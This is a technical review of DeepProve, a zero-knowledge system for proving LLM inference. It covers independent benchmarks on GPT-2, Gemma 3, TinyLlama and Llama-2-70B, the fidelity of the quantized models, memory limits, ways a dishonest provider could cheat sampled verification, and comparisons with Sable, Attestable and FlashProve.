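Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from quantization. The README gives a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% between the outputs of GPT-2 at 12 bits and those of the original. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, but not how often both versions pick the same top token. Token agreement matters more for a whole-sequence proof, because the check fails at the first disagreement. If the two versions agreed independently at 99% of positions, fewer than one in a hundred 500-token answers would match from start to finish. To be sure it can prove an answer, a provider therefore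 has to use the quantized model to generate the answer as well as to prove it.

### The open-source release

Lagrange released the code on June 3, 2026. Unlike the earlier public version, this one covers language models. It includes the prover, the verifier and working examples for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, and it can read the file formats developers usually publish language models in. In *DeepProve is open source*, an engineer posting as nikkolasg (2026) invited readers to run the benchmarks for both models. The code may not be open source in the usual sense, because it comes under a custom Lagrange License that SourcePulse warns may restrict commercial use.

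In its press release, Lagrange Labs (2026) promised proofs that customers can verify "in milliseconds, on-chain if desired". The company's documentation gives a time of under 0.5 seconds. Verification takes longer for the language models. The paper reports 1 to 3.7 seconds, and the README reports 1.3 seconds for GPT-2 and 4.3 for Gemma 3. Milliseconds may be realistic for the small networks that DeepProve started with. A few seconds is still short compared with the proving time, but a customer who has the weights of one of these small language models could rerun the 512-token pass about as quickly as verify the proof.

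The proofs are also large, at 10.7 MiB for GPT-2 and 27 MiB for Gemma 3, compared with 101 kB for zkGPT's proof. Neither DeepProve proof would fit into a single Ethereum transaction, so checking one there would require compressing it first, for example by proving that the verifier accepted it.

The press release also reports more than 12 million proofs and more than 3 million verified inferences for DeepProve. These are Lagrange's own counts, without a breakdown by model. Lagrange had already reported over 11 million proofs and 3 million inferences in the Gemma 3 announcement, less than two months after the first GPT-2 proof. A 16-token GPT-2 proof took 104 seconds in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*. At that rate, 3 million inferences would take one machine almost ten years, so most of them probably involved much smaller models.

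Many of the inferences may have come from a single demonstration. Lagrange says more than 500,000 people took part in Turing Roulette, a public event that produced 3.7 million verified inferences, enough to account for the total. It doesn't say which model produced them. In a November 2025 press release about a partnership with Oracle, Lagrange Labs had said its 3 million inferences came from "high-stakes applications".

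## The Llama roadmap and outside tests to November 2026

GPT-2 and Gemma 3 270M are very small by current standards. DeepProve's next step up is Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, but Lagrange's statements about it are hard to reconcile. In September 2025, Lagrange listed Llama among the architectures DeepProve already supported, and in the June 2026 README it named Llama 2 as one of three "confirmed working models". But when Lagrange announced the open-source release on June 3, it described "Llama-class models" as still "in active development". The same day, its engineer nikkolasg wrote that people could benchmark Llama 2 with the code, but that it was "not optimized".

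All four statements can be true if "supported" means only that the software can handle each kind of layer. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm and rotary position embeddings, as Gemma 3 does, so Lagrange had most of the necessary components by September 2025. But the smallest Llama 2 that Meta released has 7 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as Gemma 3 270M. The README gives no model size, proving time or memory requirement for Llama 2, and the performance figures in Lagrange's paper cover only GPT-2 and Gemma 3, so the best evidence on larger models comes from outside researchers.

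### Running the released code

Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve unmodified and could not get the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to work in any configuration. Some attempts failed because the program could not allocate a large enough block of memory. Others failed because of a bug in how it computes tensor dimensions, which also appeared without a GPU, so more memory alone would not have been enough. They tested a single revision of the code, so later versions may behave differently.

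Gemma 3 270M did run, on a server with an 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPU. The times include making the trace, and the rates count every token in the text.

| Text | Time | Tokens per minute | Peak main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 270 s | 14 | 60 GB |
| 256 tokens | 509 s | 30 | 95 GB |
| 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | 48 | 260 GB |
| 64-token prompt, 512-token answer | 1,319 s | 26 | 254 GB |

Sixteen times as much text took less than five times as long to prove. In the last row, a text of 576 tokens took about as long as one of 1,024, presumably because the prover pads it to that length. A one-time setup took another 295 to 460 seconds, longer than the shortest proof.

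Xia and colleagues also repeated one of Lagrange's measurements, Gemma 3 with 512 tokens on 24 processor threads. They got 57.1 tokens per minute, 89% of the 64 Lagrange had reported, which largely confirms the published rate. With the trace included, the run took 1,615 seconds, or only 19 tokens per minute.

The GPU seems to have helped mainly with the trace, which took about 50 seconds for 1,024 tokens with the GPU and about 1,080 seconds for 512 tokens without it. Proving showed no clear gain, taking about 480 seconds for 256 tokens with the GPU and 530 seconds for 512 tokens without it, although the two runs may have used different machines.

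*Bits Under ZK-LLM* best shows how proving time grows with model size. It used a version of DeepProve with adjustable precision to prove three sizes of GPT-2, each with 16 tokens on 32 processor threads. The study is not fully independent, because Yupeng Zhang also worked on the DeepProve paper.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 104 s |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 222 s |
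| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 526 s |

Large has 6.2 times as many parameters as Small and took five times as long. Medium took relatively little time, and padding is a likely reason. Small is padded to Medium's width of 1,024, so the padded models differ mainly in their number of blocks, of which Medium has twice as many. Large's width of 1,280 must be padded to 2,048.

### TinyLlama and a sample of Llama-2-70B

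Lim and Yong started from the same revision as Xia and colleagues but got further by changing the code. Their largest complete proof was for TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters and the same architecture as Llama 2. They split the model into 47 chunks and proved all of them for a text of at most eight tokens. Proving took 1,256 seconds (about 21 minutes) on a server with 128 processor cores and about a terabyte of memory. Committing to the weights took another 353 seconds, and making the trace took 88. The proof was 26 MiB and took 17.7 seconds to check.

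DeepProve's original prover, which handles the whole model in one piece, crashed on the same trace, so the successful proof depended on splitting the model up. Eight tokens is only about six words, but longer texts should take much less proving time per token. When Lim and Yong doubled the context to 16 tokens in a partial proof, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds.

Their run on Llama-2-70B is less of a milestone than the model's size suggests. They committed to the values passing between all 163 chunks but proved only five of the chunks: the two that connect to the prompt and the answer, and three picked at random. Proving took 21 minutes on a machine with 2 TB of memory. Running the quantized model on the processor to produce the trace took 13.5 hours, again for a context of at most eight tokens.

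Three random picks from 161 chunks would miss a single false one about 98% of the time. A dishonest provider could improve those odds in this setup, because the commitments determine which chunks get picked. It could keep changing a fake value and recommitting until the selection missed it. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. A real service would need to draw the random number from an outside source after the provider had fixed its commitments. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to use this method in an inference network, but they state that such a sample doesn't verify the whole inference.

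### A cost estimate for 7 billion parameters

No one has measured how long DeepProve would take on Llama-2-7B, but its published rates allow a rough illustration. At its peak rate of 174 tokens per minute on GPT-2, each token takes 0.345 seconds, or about 2.8 nanoseconds for each of the model's 124 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 19 seconds per token on similar hardware, or 2.7 hours for 500 tokens. Scaling from Lagrange's peak rate for Gemma 3 gives nearly the same result, 18 seconds per token. Scaling from the 1,615-second run by Xia and colleagues, which includes the trace, gives 82 seconds.

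The true figure could be lower, because some of the work grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Llama-2-7B has about 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. But it has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 blocks, compared with 12 heads in each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks, so it has only seven times as many softmax weights for a text of the same length. It needs about ten times as many lookups for the activation function it uses in place of GPT-2's GELU.

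Other factors could make the proof slower. A larger model may need more precise arithmetic, which can require larger lookup tables. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, enlarging two of GPT-2's tables from 16 to 24 bits raised the proving time from 103 to 266 seconds. A prover that runs out of memory must also move data to and from disk, and it may not finish.

### Memory

DeepProve stores each quantized weight as an eight-byte integer, although the values would fit in far fewer bytes, and each field element takes 32 bytes. For 7 billion parameters, this comes to 56 GB for the integers and 224 GB for the field elements, before counting the trace, which can be larger still. Gemma 3 270M needed 260 GB for 1,024 tokens, while its weights would take about 9 GB as field elements, or somewhat more with padding.

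GPU memory is a tighter limit. Xia and colleagues could not even finish committing to Gemma 3 270M on a 40 GB card. The obstacle was the table for its large vocabulary, which holds well over half of the model's parameters.

Lim and Yong partly solved the problem by keeping the integer weights on disk and converting them to field elements in small batches. Committing to the 70-billion-parameter model then used about 60 GB of working memory, although memory use had peaked at 387 GB during loading. Running the model still required holding all the integer weights in memory. Lagrange's distributed proving could also help, but the company has published no Llama results for it.

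### Fidelity of the quantized model

A proof of a quantized Llama is of little use if the quantized model behaves very differently from the original. In Lim and Yong's first attempt, TinyLlama wrote nonsense because DeepProve's general-purpose quantization had limited each number in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every block reads and adds to, to 12 bits. Using about 24 bits per number fixed most of the problem, and agreement with the original model's tokens on 16 short prompts rose from 16% to about 90%.

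In a larger test on Wikipedia text, the repaired model picked the same top token as the original at only 84.8 to 84.9% of 334,705 positions, and its perplexity rose from 11.94 to 12.95. Much of the disagreement may be harmless, since two tokens can be almost equally likely. But a customer who expects the standard TinyLlama would often get a different answer, even with a valid proof.

Larger Llama models may be more sensitive to reduced precision. In simulations for *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, reducing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to 12 bits raised its perplexity on web text from 9.12 to 17.30, while 16 bits left it almost unchanged. Proving inference for small GPT-2 models took hardly any longer at 16 bits. But when Lim and Yong tried a 16-bit setting throughout TinyLlama, some intermediate values became too large and the run failed.

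Normalization caused even more damage in the simulations. The study used a lookup table for the square root in RMSNorm, and in some models the inputs to this table span a very wide range. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, they ran from 0 to about 65,000, so a 16-bit table had a spacing of almost 1 and about two-thirds of the inputs rounded to zero. With 16-bit tables, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose more than a thousandfold, and 24-bit tables for RMSNorm brought it back to normal. DeepProve checks normalization differently, so it may avoid this failure, but good results on GPT-2 don't guarantee good results on Llama.

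Repeatability is a separate problem. Lim and Yong ran the same quantized TinyLlama on the same input several times on a GPU, and 4 of 20 repeats gave different tokens. Even an honest provider can't prove an answer if the run that DeepProve proves gives different tokens from the ones the customer received.

### Setup and privacy

A public service needs parameters from a ceremony, not the test parameters that Lim and Yong used, and they must be at least as long as the largest list the prover commits to. After padding, the vocabulary table has 2²⁸ entries in Gemma 3 270M and 2²⁷ in Llama-2-7B. If the code commits to each matrix separately, parameters long enough for Gemma would also work for Llama.

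It is less clear whether the released code hides the weights. Lagrange advertises that DeepProve protects them. But Lim and Yong's prototype has no masking, and they don't list removing a masking step among their changes, so the public revision they started from probably had none either.

This matters little for Llama, whose weights anyone can download, but a great deal for a company that wants to keep its model secret. Xia and colleagues also warn that if the weights are secret, a provider could keep the advertised architecture and parameter count but choose weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof would still pass.

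### Systems that prove larger models

By November 2026, other developers had reported proofs for much larger models, including a Llama model. Attestable, a startup that launched in August 2026 with $20 million in seed funding, reported results for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Solberg's Sable handles models with about 32 billion parameters. Solberg attributes a third system, FlashProve, to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. FlashProve proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small part of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token.

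| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed, tokens per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One Nvidia H100 GPU | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.15 billion parameters active per token | One Nvidia H100 GPU | 111, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |

Sable's speed works out at 23 milliseconds per token, compared with an estimated 19 seconds for DeepProve on a model less than a quarter of the size. The gap is partly due to hardware, since DeepProve's published rates come from ordinary processors. Sable also uses 31-bit numbers, which are much faster to multiply than DeepProve's 254-bit ones, and its measurement spreads the time spent on the weights over 4,096 tokens.

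By default, each FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the token that follows. FlashProve's speed figure counts the whole window, so each checked token takes about nine seconds. An optional mode checks every token of a reply but doesn't require each one to be the model's top choice. Sable checks the entire answer, including where it stops and any random sampling.

FlashProve hides the weights, but the provider has to replace each commitment after at most 688,127 batches. Sable doesn't hide them, so Solberg recommends it for open-weight models and for auditors. Attestable describes its proofs as zero-knowledge.

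The strength of the evidence also varies. Solberg released Sable's code and the scripts for every measurement. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but checked the program that implements it only by testing. Attestable's figures are the company's own. According to noze, the company labels them alpha results and currently limits texts to 16,000 tokens.

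These systems also prove quantized models, and the quantized models' agreement with the originals is only somewhat better than in Lim and Yong's result for TinyLlama. On Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's version of Maverick does so at 91 to 93%. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project separate from FlashProve, proposes keeping the provider's normal floating-point model and checking random samples of its work within rounding tolerances. This avoids quantization but does not guarantee that every step is correct. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.
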